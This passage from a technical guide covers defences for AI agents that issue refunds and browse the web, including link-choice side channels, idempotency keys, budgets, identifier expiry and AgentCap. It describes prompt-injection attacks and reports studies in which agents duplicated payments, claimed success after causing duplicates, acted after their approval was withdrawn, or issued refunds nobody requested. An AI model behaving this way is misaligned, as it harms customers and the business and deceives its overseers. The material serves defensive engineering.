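The formula counts only which addresses the model visits and in what order. An observer can also measure the time between requests, and a page can include instructions to wait for a particular time. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested timing as a way to send one of four messages. The observer identified the right message in 58.6% of the trials that produced a signal, compared with 93.8% when the agent chose among four links. Timing is therefore a less reliable channel than link choice, but a strict calculation would have to include it.

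### Leaks without a planted instruction

Liang and colleagues' main finding is that a web page can extract information from an agent without telling it to reveal any. The page links to references on different topics, and the agent opens the one that suits its task. In their example, a user asks why influenza can be more dangerous than COVID-19 for children. The first page offers links on clinical outcomes and biological mechanisms, and the agent picks biological mechanisms. The next page offers links on immune response and pathogenesis. After two ordinary clicks, the site's owner knows roughly what the agent is researching.

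A longer list of links didn't help the attacker. Accuracy fell from 93.8% with four links to 50% with sixteen. If the errors were spread evenly over the wrong links, each choice conveyed about 1.6 of a possible 2 bits with four links, and only about 1.0 of a possible 4 with sixteen. The formula gives an upper limit, and an agent that isn't deliberately encoding a message may stay well below it.

The researchers therefore built a system that uses a series of increasingly narrow questions. They tested it on four agents, each with three models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across 500 questions, the system needed an average of 6.5 pages per question and recovered the topics with an F1 score of 0.89. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the attacker finds most of the true topics and adds few false ones. When the researchers replaced one agent's choices with random ones, the F1 score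 for that agent fell from 0.81 to 0.10, so the information came from the choices.

The test favoured the attacker because the researchers placed his link on 2,600 pages that the agents had visited early in trial runs. A real attacker would have to get his link onto pages that an agent happens to read. Four existing defences, which filter text, check that actions fit the task or track private data, lowered the scores by at most 0.03, but none restricted which addresses the agent could open. OpenAI's rule should interfere with this attack because the attack creates its pages during the conversation. Anthropic's ban on following links should also interfere with it.

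This matters to anyone relying on a model's resistance to prompt injection, because even a model that ignores every planted instruction has to choose which page to read, and a sensible choice depends on what the user asked.

### Who can see the requests

The limit of $k \log_2 N$ bits applies to anyone who can see the model's requests. An attacker can see requests for pages on his own site in its server log, but he usually can't see requests for pages on other sites.

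A closed internal catalogue is much less exposed for this reason. Suppose a customer's letter makes the support assistant read 20 of 36 registered documents in an order that spells out another customer's name. The arithmetic is the same, but the sequence appears only in the shop's own log, which the customer who wrote the letter can't read.

Some catalogues include documents hosted elsewhere, and fetching these can reveal information to outsiders. If `doc_9` is a manual on a supplier's website, the supplier sees a request each time the resolver fetches it. A shared file may show its owner when someone last opened it. The shop can avoid both leaks by copying outside documents into its own store on a fixed schedule, so that the timing and choice of requests don't depend on any conversation.

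An allowlist of trustworthy sites also removes most observers, but may not remove all of them. dyb lists a June 2026 flaw in Claude Code that let data out through Hugging Face, a site the agent could open without asking. The fix removed Hugging Face from the allowlist.

OpenAI applies the copying idea to the web in an optional ChatGPT setting called Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT then reads only stored copies of web pages, and no live request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that a stored page can still contain planted instructions that affect an answer. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that the setting also disables agent mode and deep research, and that OpenAI says some risk remains, for example through connected apps.

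Liang and colleagues propose a method that keeps live access to the web. When the agent reads a page, the software fetches everything the page links to, regardless of what the user asked, and the agent chooses among the local copies. The site's owner sees the same requests whichever copy the agent chooses, so this first choice reveals nothing. If the agent needs pages beyond those copies, the software fetches them along with randomly chosen pages, all in random order.

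This lowered the attacker's F1 score from 0.89 to 0.39. He still found nearly all the true topics, but most of his guesses were wrong. The agents fetched 4.3 times as many pages and used about 1.3 times as many tokens. The method would be risky on pages where opening a link has an effect, such as confirming a subscription, so the software would need to skip those pages.

### Choosing a level of access

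The decision depends mainly on what else is in the conversation.

| Access | When it's suitable | What to set |
|---|---|---|
| Registered resources | Developers or the server can list what the task needs | Copy outside documents into the shop's own store |
| Seen addresses | The task needs unpredictable pages, and the conversation contains little that is private | Accept addresses from the user and from search, don't follow links from fetched pages, and limit fetches for the whole conversation |
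| No live web access | The conversation contains private data and text from strangers | Remove the web tools, or allow only stored copies |

For web access, the support assistant belongs in the last row because it reads customers' letters and payment records. It can still use registered documents, including copies of suppliers' manuals and recall notices.

To answer the clerk's question about the kettle, the shop can provide a second assistant that has web search but no access to customers' data. The clerk types the product's name, and the assistant looks for a recall. A hostile page may still mislead this assistant, but the assistant can leak only what the clerk typed and its standing instructions. As with the analysts' query results, the answer should go straight to the clerk's screen and not into the support assistant's conversation.

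If the shop insists on one assistant for both jobs, it should let the assistant fetch pages from only a few sites whose logs and visitor statistics outsiders can't read. It should also set a low limit on total fetches and use the formula to decide whether it can accept the possible loss.

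## Making repeated calls safe

Suppose the clerk approves a $10 refund because order 1182 arrived late. The model calls `refund_payment` with `pay_1` and 1000 cents. The card processor sends the money, but the connection fails before its reply reaches the server. The server reports a timeout, the model calls the tool again, and the customer receives $20.

If the shop issues 100,000 refunds and loses the reply to 0.5% of them, the outcome of 500 refunds is unknown. If all 500 went through and the assistant retries each one once, the shop pays 500 customers twice.

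The resolver's checks don't prevent a second refund, because the clerk is allowed to issue refunds and $35 of the payment is still left. A full refund is safer because it leaves nothing to refund again, but this only works if the balance is up to date. It also doesn't stop a repeated call from issuing store credit twice or sending a customer the same email twice.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique value that the caller attaches to an operation. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service doesn't perform the operation again.

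### How often agents repeat an action

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, gave nine models routine work such as billing customers and sending email through simulated services. He made some calls fail and kept a hidden record of what had really happened. The six strongest models repeated an action at very different rates, depending on the fault:

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
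|---|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply was lost | A timeout | 0.5% |
| The service carried it out but reported an internal error | An error | 8% |
| The service carried it out 90 seconds late | A timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

Before retrying after a timeout, strong models usually check whether the action took effect. This works if the action has already happened. If the request is still on its way, the model sees no effect and retries, and both requests take effect. If the network delivers a request twice, the model sees no error and has no reason to check.

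Two weaker models made duplicates in 18% of runs with a lost reply and 47% of runs with a false error. Li had also told every model to do each thing exactly once. When he removed that sentence for six of the models, their duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could resolve.

The assistant is unlikely to tell the clerk about the duplicate. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

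Adding automatic retries below the model reduced the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%, because the software repeated the request before the model could check anything. When Li instead let every service accept idempotency keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%.

### The procedure, step by step

The shop's server can handle an approved refund as follows:

1. Create the key outside the model. When the clerk approves the refund, the server stores the approval and generates a random key for it.
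2. Insert the key into a table of operations, together with the clerk's number and a fingerprint of the request. The fingerprint is a hash of the tool name, the payment's real number and the amount. The table allows each key only once.
3. Mark the row "in progress" in the same insert, and commit it before sending anything.
4. Send the refund to the card processor with the same key.
5. Save the processor's reply in the row and mark it "done".
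6. If another call arrives with this key, return the saved reply and send nothing.

```
def refund_once(approval, clerk, payment, amount):
    mark = fingerprint("refund", payment, amount)
    if operations.insert(approval.key, clerk, mark, "in progress"):
        reply = processor.refund(payment, amount, approval.key)
        operations.finish(approval.key, reply)
        return reply

    earlier = operations.find(approval.key)
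    require(earlier.fingerprint == mark)
    if earlier.state == "done":
        return earlier.reply
    return "This refund is still in progress."
```

In the resolver, the code that handles repeated calls should run after the check on the clerk's rights but before the checks on the remaining balance and the limits. This order prevents a clerk who has lost the right to issue refunds from reading old results, and it prevents a repeated call from counting twice against a limit. If the balance check came first, repeating a full refund would return "This item is not available", and the clerk might conclude that the customer never got the money.

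The saved reply should include the time and the refund's number. Otherwise the model may give the clerk the impression that there was a second refund.

Web services have used this method for years, but it has no finished standard. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The current draft is dated 22 October 2026 and expires on 25 April 2027. Services still differ in where the key goes. PayPal takes it in a header called `PayPal-Request-Id`, and Square takes it in the body of the request.

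For services whose callers choose their own keys, the draft also recommends looking up each key together with something only the server knows about the caller. Otherwise, a caller who guesses someone else's key could receive that person's saved reply. The shop's server generates its own keys and can make them unique across the whole shop. If they were unique only to each clerk, a colleague who took over the case could repeat the refund.

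### Simultaneous calls and changed amounts

Checking for the key and storing it must be a single step, as with the resolver's limits. If two calls with the same key arrive at the same time, both try to insert the row, and the database accepts only one.

All copies of the server must use the same table of keys. Model Context Protocol now lets any request go to any copy of a server, which is meant to avoid the need for shared storage. That works for sessions, but if each copy kept its own keys, a copy would treat a retry as a new call if the original had gone to a different copy.

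The call that loses the race should get an error message that the refund is in progress. The draft recommends HTTP status 409 for this error. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises a caller who receives it to wait and retry with the same key, because a new key can start a second operation.

A repeated call may also have the right key but a different amount. The fingerprints don't match, so the server returns an error, as the draft recommends and as Stripe does. If the server returned the saved reply, the model might report a refund of $15 when the customer had received $10. A clerk who wants to change the amount first has to confirm that the $10 refund failed and isn't still running.

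### A crash midway

If the server crashes during a refund, the table shows only part of what happened:

| When the server crashes | State of the row | Has the money gone? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the insert | No row | No |
| After the insert, before the processor acts | In progress | No |
| After the processor acts, before the server saves the reply | In progress | Yes |
| After the server saves the reply | Done | Yes |

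A row marked "in progress" can therefore mean that the customer has the money or that nobody has sent it. The code above would return "still in progress" forever, so the shop also needs a background job that finds old rows in this state and settles them. If the card processor accepts keys, the job can resend the request with the same key. If the refund went through the first time, the processor returns the original result.

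Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this by crashing an agent system at chosen points. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, the full system never repeated an action, while three simpler versions each did so in 117. When Xu turned off the part that checks the outcome after a crash, the system still never repeated an action, but in all 100 trials where it crashed just after acting, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened. In the shop, such a system would never pay a refund twice, but it could leave a customer waiting for one that nobody had sent.

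The trials reused 24 invented cases on one machine at a time, so they are better evidence that the mechanism works than of how often it would fail in a business. The full system ran at about a seventh of the simplest version's speed, partly because it also kept a tamper-evident log. Even its slowest setup, which wrote to an external USB drive, handled three actions a second. At that rate, 100,000 refunds would take a little over nine hours.

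A client that closes the connection can create the same uncertainty. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), closing the response stream cancels the call, and the server should stop work as soon as practical. If the server has already sent the refund to the processor, stopping won't undo it, so the server should wait for the processor's reply and save it for the next call.

A request's outcome can also be unknown after a reply arrives, which is how Stripe treats a request that returned status 500 (an internal error). In the older version of Stripe's interface, which still includes most of its functions, a retry with the same key returns the same saved error. A job that retries until it succeeds would therefore keep running until Stripe deleted the key, and the next attempt might then issue a second refund. The job should instead look up the payment's refunds. Stripe's *API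 v2 overview* describes newer behaviour, in which a retry runs the failed work again without duplicating what had already succeeded.

### When the processor doesn't accept keys

The shop's own table can stop a repeated refund request before it leaves the server, but without a key the processor can't recognize a repeat that reaches it. After a timeout, the server can fetch recent refunds from the processor and retry only if this refund isn't among them. If the processor allows notes, the shop should attach the approval's number to each refund, because two $10 refunds to the same card otherwise look identical.

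*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* calls this kind of check "best effort protection", because a duplicate can still occur between the check and the retry. Li proves a stronger limit. Suppose the server retries if it finds no refund after ten minutes. This is correct if the original request never arrived, but if the request is delayed and takes effect after eleven minutes, the customer receives two refunds. The server can't distinguish the two cases when it retries, because the evidence is the same in both. Waiting longer doesn't solve this, because the request could be delayed even longer.

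Waiting does work if the processor guarantees a maximum delay. If every request takes effect within $\Delta$ seconds or not at all, and new refunds take up to $\lambda$ seconds to appear in the list, the server can safely check once

$$\Delta + \lambda$$

seconds have passed since it sent the request. When Li delayed requests by exactly 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting a full hour gave only 84%. With keys on every service and software that attached them, the figure was 94%, and runs took a minute and a half on average.

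If the shop controls the other system, it can make the change conditional. For example, an update can set a return's status to "refunded" only if the status is still "approved", so a second attempt changes nothing. In Xu's trials with lost or delayed replies, the simpler systems repeated every new alert and every ticket update but none of the conditional changes.

If the processor offers neither keys nor a reliable list, the server should stop and ask a person. On services that Li's agents had no way to check, they usually asked a human and made duplicates in 13% of runs. On services they could check, they trusted the answer even if it was out of date, and made duplicates in about 30% of runs.

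### When the model makes a fresh call

An ordinary program that retries a request still has the original in memory, so it can easily send the same key. A model writes a new tool call instead. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) gives three reasons a model might repeat a call: a timeout, an unclear result, or a long conversation from which the application has cut the earlier call. Someone could also plant an instruction in a letter to request the refund again.

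If the server makes a key for each tool call, a repeated call gets a new key and the customer gets a second refund. Stripe's libraries can generate keys automatically, but only for retries within one library call. For other retries, Stripe advises developers to store a key and supply it with every attempt. The request ID in the Model Context Protocol can't serve as the key either, because the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires a client that loses its connection to send the request again under a new ID.

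Another option is to let the model supply the key. Li's agents attached a key in 98% of runs, and none of the 432 late requests retried with the original key produced a duplicate. But in 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate. In two more cases, the model created a new key for the retry, for example by adding `-retry1` to the old one, and both retries produced duplicates.

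Models can also pick the wrong key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Luna a timeout, the valid key and an invalid one. When the prompt labelled the invalid key "Candidate recovery key", Luna retried with the valid key in 10 of 40 trials, used the invalid one in 11 and left the problem unresolved in 19. When the label was "Alternative key string", it chose correctly in 39 of 40. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra were right every time, so a stronger model may avoid this mistake. Still, a customer's letter can contain a string with any label, which is a good reason not to let the model handle keys. ScopeGate's rule that every such action needs a key helps only if trusted code supplies the key.

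The shop also has to decide what one key stands for:

| One key for each | The model makes a fresh call | The model makes a new plan | A legitimate second refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Pays again | Pays again | Goes through |
| Planned step | Blocked, if the software matches the call to the same step | Pays again | Goes through as a new step |
| Order | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked by mistake |
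| Approved refund | Blocked | Blocked | Goes through after a new approval |

Keys for planned steps suit an application that stores the plan and carries out its steps in order. They fail if a crash or a shortened conversation makes the model plan again, because the same refund then becomes a new step with a new key.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent, the action, its details and a block of time. The model can then retry with a fresh call and get the same key, but only within the same block. If blocks last ten minutes and a retry comes one minute after the first attempt, about one retry in ten falls into the next block and issues a second refund. Longer blocks reduce this risk but are more likely to merge two refunds that the clerk meant to issue separately.

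A key for the whole order makes that second mistake permanent. Suppose the customer gets $10 on Monday for the late delivery and should get another $10 on Thursday for a broken lid. The payment and amount are the same, so the fingerprints match and the server returns Monday's reply. The model tells the clerk that the refund went through, but the customer never receives the second $10.

The best choice for the shop is one key for each approved refund. When the clerk confirms the prompt, the server stores the payment and amount under an identifier such as `apr_1`, and the model calls `issue_refund` with that identifier. The customer receives one refund no matter how many times the model makes the call. The model can't change the amount because it passes only the identifier, and two clicks on the same prompt count as one approval.

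Thursday's refund needs a new approval with its own key. The server should word the approval prompt so that an accidental repeat is easy to notice: "You refunded $10 to this card on Monday for a late delivery. Refund another $10?" If the outcome of an earlier refund of the same payment is still unknown, the server shouldn't offer a new approval until someone has established whether that refund went through.

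### The protocol's idempotentHint

A tool's definition in the Model Context Protocol can include `idempotentHint`, which indicates whether the client can safely call the tool again with the same arguments. The default is false. When the value is true, a client might, for example, retry a call after a failure (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Setting the hint to true doesn't make a tool idempotent. A developer can set it on a refund tool that pays every time, and a client that retries calls because of the hint will then issue duplicate refunds. Clients following the protocol treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server, and the post advises developers to keep their guarantees "in deterministic controls". The shop can set the hint to true for `issue_refund` because the operations table makes the tool idempotent, so a reviewer should check for the table rather than rely on the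 hint.

Li would like the protocol to add a standard argument for idempotency keys, a way to check the status of every action, and published limits on delays.

### How long to keep the records

A record has to last until the latest moment a repeat could arrive. If the shop allows retries for 24 hours after the first attempt, and a queue can hold a message for up to 6 hours, a retry sent at the last moment can arrive

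$$24 + 6 = 30$$

hours after the first attempt. The server must therefore keep each record for at least 30 hours, and somewhat longer in practice because clocks differ and queues sometimes exceed their limits. Rows marked "in progress" shouldn't expire at all until the background job or a person has settled them. The registry row for `pay_1` expires much sooner, so the shop can't store the key there.

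The card processor's retention period matters too. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that the older interface may delete keys once they are 24 hours old and treats a later request with the same key as new. If the 6-hour queue sits between the shop's server and Stripe, a retry that joins it after 20 hours could reach Stripe after 26 and pay the customer again. The shop has to stop adding retries to the queue after

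$$24 - 6 = 18$$

hours, or have the software that empties the queue discard any retry more than 24 hours after the first attempt. If the outcome is still unknown by then, Stripe advises against retrying with either the old key or a new one. The shop should look up the refund and, if that doesn't settle it, contact Stripe.

Other services keep keys for different periods. Stripe's newer interface recognizes a repeated call for 30 days. Checkout.com's *Idempotency* (2024) gives a default of 24 hours for live payments but only 120 seconds in the test environment, so a test that retries after three minutes can produce a duplicate that wouldn't occur in live use. The billing service Chargebee allows 30 minutes, which is too short for a retry that might wait 6 hours in a queue.

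These calculations cover automatic retries, which stop at a known time, but a model can repeat a refund call whenever someone reopens the conversation, perhaps a week later. The shop can delete the processor's full reply after a couple of days, but it should keep the approval's identifier, key, payment, amount and outcome for as long as it keeps its payment records. A late call with `apr_1` will then still find the completed refund.

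## Setting limits and expiry

The resolver judges one call at a time, so an attacker may still do harm with many calls that each pass every check. Suppose the server rejects refunds above $50, but planted text in a batch of letters makes the assistant issue 200 refunds of $50. The shop loses

$$200 \times 50 = 10{,}000$$

dollars. The server can prevent this with a call budget, which limits the number of calls, or the total amount, that a task or identifier may use. It can also make identifiers expire, so that a forgotten or leaked one stops working.

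### Which limits the server needs

| Limit | Harm it bounds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per task | Loops, and long sequences that leak data or run up costs | A few expensive calls |
| Calls per identifier | Repeated use of one payment or document | The same action on many items |
| Rows or bytes returned | Bulk copying of customers' data | Many small reads |
| Running time | A query that ties up the database | Many quick queries |
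| Amount per action | One large wrong refund | Many small refunds |
| Total amount | The combined loss from all refunds | Wrong refunds up to the total |

A limit restricts only the quantity it counts. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) limited agents' steps, as many frameworks do, and measured their spending on model usage. In the worst case, spending reached 1,395% of the intended dollar cap. Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overspending, from 21 open-source projects. In the most expensive case, a user lost about $2,150. Because Khan searched specifically for such reports, they show that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

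In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) tested a system that refuses any single refund above $500. They work for Skilder, which makes the system. A user asked for a $1,200 refund. In 60 trials with six models, the models tried to exceed the limit only once, and no refund above $500 went through. In nine trials, a model issued a $500 refund that the customer hadn't agreed to, when it should have passed the request to someone with more authority. The limit applied to each call separately, so it would have allowed refunds of $500, $500 and $200. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, makes the same criticism of rules that examine one transaction at a time.

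Capping the total amount isn't always enough either, because a cap high enough for one large legitimate payment also allows several small wrong ones. In an example from *ActWithin* (2026), a cap on the total allows three wrong payments of 4 units each, a loss of 12, while allowing only one payment limits the loss to 4.

If the server allows $n$ refunds of at most $a$ dollars each, and a total of $T$, the most it can pay out is

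$$\min(n \times a,\ T)$$

With a limit of three refunds of up to $50 each and a total of $100 per conversation, the shop can lose at most $100 in one conversation. But if 100 letters contain the same planted text, it can still lose $10,000, so it also needs daily totals for each clerk and for the whole shop. An attacker who uses up the shop-wide total stops every legitimate refund for the rest of the day, so the server should alert a manager well before that happens.

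When a manager approves one larger refund, the limits for the next one should stay the same. *Provable Authority* (2026) gives the example of an agent with standing limits of $5,000 and $25,000. A person can approve a $50,000 payment to a new vendor, but the old limits still apply to the agent's next payment.

### Counting parallel calls

The resolver's `limits.reserve` checks a budget and reserves a share of it in one step. Khan tested what happens when these steps are separate, using three agents that shared a budget of 60 units, where each agent's call used 23. In all 30 trials, all three agents checked the budget before any of them had recorded its use, so together they used 69. When a lock made each agent check and reserve in one step, none of 30 trials went over budget. The trials were nearly identical, so they show how the overrun happens but can't be used to estimate how often it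 would cause trouble in practice.

The shop can check and reserve in one database statement:

```
UPDATE budgets
SET used_cents = used_cents + 4500
WHERE conversation = 88213
  AND used_cents + 4500 <= 10000;
```

If the database reports that it changed one row, the server has reserved $45 and can send the refund. If it changed none, the budget is too low and the server refuses. When two refunds arrive together, the database makes the second wait for the first, then tests the condition again with the new total. The server should update the clerk's and the shop's daily totals in the same transaction, so that it can undo every update if any total would exceed its limit.

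The server must reject negative amounts before this statement runs, because a refund of −$45 would add to the budget. Version 0.0.3 of *Concordat* (2026), a library for running agents, accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its budget by handing a negative share to another agent. This bug is related to the NaN bug in ScopeGate.

After the call, the server releases the reservation only if the card processor confirms that no money moved. When usage isn't known in advance, as with running time or bytes, *Agent libOS* (2026) reserves the most an operation could use and later deducts the measured amount, or the full reservation if it has no better figure. High estimates can block legitimate work. Khan's locked version reserved 31 units for each call that used 23, so it admitted one agent when the budget would have covered two. Refunds avoid this problem because the server knows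 the exact amount beforehand.

### Budgets for several agents

Suppose the support assistant passes refunds to a second agent that handles finance. If each has its own counter and a limit of $100, they can pay out $200 for one task. The simplest fix is to keep a single counter for the task in the shop's database and have every copy of the server update it. *Agent libOS* counts each operation against the agent that performs it and every agent above it, so an agent can't exceed its limit by delegating work.

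*Concordat* divides the budget instead. When one agent gives work to another, the second agent's allowance comes out of the first's. This removes the need for a shared counter, but it can leave part of the budget with an agent that can't use it. In one of Khan's tests, the software split 60 units equally among three agents that each had to reserve 31 to make a call, so none could make one.

Canceling an allowance is also difficult. In an example from *TrustBound* (2026), an agent has claimed $300 for a $500 trip. If someone cancels that allowance, the $300 stays reserved because the agent may already have spent it. A shared counter suits the shop better, since every refund already goes through the same server.

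### How long an identifier should last

Model Context Protocol no longer has sessions, so a server can't clean up when one ends. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that developers now have to give each handle an owner, a lifetime and a way to remove it.

A fixed timeout ends an identifier a set time after its creation, which may interrupt a clerk who is still working. An idle timeout ends it after a period without activity. On its own, an idle timeout may never take effect, because a model that is stuck in a loop or following a planted instruction can use the identifier every few minutes. The shop can combine them, so that an identifier expires at

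$$\min(t_{\text{created}} + F,\ t_{\text{active}} + I)$$

where $F$ is the fixed limit and $I$ the idle limit. With limits of two hours and 30 minutes, an identifier that the server created at 10:02 expires at 10:40 if the last activity was at 10:10, and at 12:02 if the clerk keeps working. Only the clerk's own actions, such as sending a message, should count as activity.

Identifiers that allow changes should expire sooner than those that allow only reading. A model could use an old `pay_2` to move money after the clerk has moved on to another task, while an old `doc_7` only returns a letter that the clerk may read anyway. The shop's registry therefore keeps document identifiers valid for up to two hours and payment identifiers for 15 minutes. Identifiers that expire quickly still need a budget, because a model can make many calls in 15 minutes.

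Some refunds need approval from a manager, who may not answer until the next morning, after `pay_2` has expired. The server should store the request separately, with the payment's real number, the amount and its own deadline. When the manager approves, the server checks the clerk's rights, the balance and the budgets again before it sends the money. The Model Context Protocol's extension for long tasks gives a task the status `input_required` while it waits for input. The task's lifetime runs from its creation, so if a developer sets it to one hour, the server may discard the request before the manager sees it.

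### Withdrawing access early

The server should withdraw access before the expiry time when the clerk signs out, closes the case or loses the right to issue refunds. It can't rely on the model to notice. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gave five models 18 tasks with instructions to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. Partway through, he withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The service itself did not check, and the table shows how often the models completed the change without authorization:

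| Model | No notice | Notice during the task | Tool for checking the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

(The totals for Fable leave out runs that Anthropic's API refused.) Notices worked very well with the three strongest models. But a server has to know about the change to send a notice, and then it can simply refuse the call.

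Santos-Grueiro also found that LangChain's approval feature and the OpenHands toolkit run an approved call without rereading the approval. In five of the 17 published vulnerabilities he examined, an approval remained valid after something it depended on changed, such as a script rewritten after a person approved it. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes a token that contains a hash of the relevant facts and stops working if they change. For a refund, those facts would include the payment's remaining balance.

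With a registry, the server can revoke an identifier by deleting its row. Signed tokens require the server to keep a list of revoked ones, but the list can stay short because the server can drop each entry once its token expires.

A limit on uses also requires a table, because a token doesn't change when it is used and the server has to record the use. Recording only the token's number doesn't prevent repeated actions. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports 10,152 trials in which agents were left unsure whether an action had succeeded. In 39.8% of them, the agents proposed an equivalent action again. A server that tracked only used tokens rejected the old token but issued a new one for each of these requests, so one approval could lead to two payments.

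The problem disappeared when the server stored the approval and how many uses remained, as long as the receiving service also recognized repeated keys. This held whether the agent carried a signed token or only a reference to the stored row.

Xu and colleagues also keep revocations in the same table, so the database determines whether a revocation or a use came first. They ran 28,200 races between the two and found no errors. If approval and payment are in separate systems, there is a gap. In one of Santos-Grueiro's designs, the approval system issues a single-use reservation that remains valid until it expires, even if someone withdraws the approval. If it lasts $\tau$ seconds and each system's clock is within $\epsilon$ seconds of the correct time, the payment happens no later than

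$$\tau + 2\epsilon$$

seconds after the system issued the reservation. With a 30-second reservation and clocks accurate to one second, that is 32 seconds.

Revoking an agent's access also has to revoke any part of it that the agent passed to others, because a worker may take a job from a queue after the clerk has cancelled the task. In *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026), the server's table links each grant to the one it came from. The server refuses a call if someone has revoked the grant or any grant above it.

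### What to return for an expired identifier

A model that isn't under attack will sometimes use an identifier that has just expired, and "This item is not available" doesn't help it recover. The server can be more specific if the expired row belongs to the same clerk and conversation, because the reply then reveals nothing new. To make this possible, it should keep expired rows for a day or so before it deletes them. The reply could be:

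```
{
  "error": "expired",
  "message": "pay_2 has expired. Call list_payments for a new identifier."
}
```

The server still sends the usual message when an identifier belongs to another clerk or a manager has withdrawn access. Specific reasons can help agents complete tasks safely. On 100 tasks that included an attack, Xu and colleagues found that agents safely completed 9 without structured feedback about a refusal, 37 with it, and 55 when they used the reason to make a new plan.

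`list_payments` takes no arguments, so the model can't use it to reach another order or request a longer lifetime for the aliases. The server gets the order number from the open case, checks the clerk's current rights and returns new aliases, such as `pay_3`.

The server must tie the budget to the conversation and to payment 774120, whichever identifier the model uses for the payment. If each new identifier came with a new budget, the model could reset the limit by asking for a new list.

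When a refund would exceed the budget, the server can reply that the refund needs a manager's approval. It shouldn't give the remaining amount, since the model may respond by issuing a smaller refund that nobody asked for. ToolFence, by Li and colleagues, similarly holds some denied calls until trusted software or an isolated reviewer model approves those exact arguments for that task.

### Temporary links to stored files

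Many file storage services can create a temporary signed link, often called a presigned URL. The link contains the file's location, an expiry time and a signature, and it works without a login. A developer might give one to the model so that another tool can open a scanned letter.

Anyone who has a signed download link can download the file until the link expires. A planted instruction could make the model send the link to an outsider, or someone could find it in a copied chat or a log. The storage service checks only the signature and expiry time, so the download bypasses the resolver's permission checks and budgets. A single link usually can't be cancelled without moving the file or disabling the credentials that signed the link, which breaks other links too.

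The server should therefore fetch the file with its own login and return the text. If the clerk wants to see the original scan, the application can show a button that leads to the shop's server. The server checks the clerk's login, then either sends the file or redirects the browser to a link that lasts 60 seconds and never enters the conversation.

### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) combines many of these controls in a system that runs between an agent and its MCP servers. For each tool call, a policy engine decides whether to issue a signed token, and a gateway checks the token before forwarding the call. The token specifies the agent, action, resource, session and stated purpose, along with an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. The gateway looks up revocations and the number of remaining calls separately, so the system needs stored state too.

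In the banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. To get it, the agent must hold a token for checking the balance and state one of two permitted purposes. The purpose requirement is weak because the model writes the purpose, and planted text can influence what it writes.

This limits calls and time but not money. The policy language has no field for a maximum amount, and Suresh and Gao describe no limit on how many tokens a session can obtain one after another. A shop using AgentCap would still have to enforce its own totals.

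AgentCap also checks where important arguments came from. The banking policy protects the recipient's account and labels each source of text as trusted or untrusted. The engine issues no token if the account appears only in untrusted text, such as a note in a transaction record, but the call can proceed if the account also appears in the user's request. Like PACT, this check can't determine whether to use `pay_1` or `pay_2`.

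The agent also needs a trust score of at least 0.8 to send money. By default, the score starts at 0.8, and each refused or suspicious call multiplies it by 0.7. Each normal call closes 1% of the gap to 1. After one mistake the score is 0.56, and it takes $n$ normal calls to recover, where

$$1 - 0.44 \times 0.99^n \ge 0.8$$

The smallest such $n$ is 79. An attacker could exploit this to stop payments by making the model attempt one forbidden action. A third refusal lowers the score below 0.3, and AgentCap then revokes all the agent's access.

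AgentCap lets an agent pass its access to another agent in the same session, but only for the same action and resource, with no more calls and no later expiry. In controlled tests, it rejected all nine attempts to widen such access or reuse it in another session. The published rule doesn't require the first agent to give up the calls it passes on, so a developer should test whether both agents can each make a call under a one-call limit.

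Suresh and Gao tested the system on all 949 attacks in AgentDojo and 1,054 in InjecAgent, another collection of attacks on agents:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without and with | Drop in tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63%, 5.09% | 73.61%, 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23%, 0% | 75.68%, 75.04% | 7.2 points |
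| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24%, 8.63% | 74.10%, 69.92% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95%, 0% | 72.96%, 69.92% | 2.0 points |

Progent, an earlier system in which a model writes the policy, blocked about as many of the AgentDojo attacks with GPT-4o. But it completed only 59.64% of tasks under attack, because its policies often rejected legitimate values that the model hadn't anticipated.

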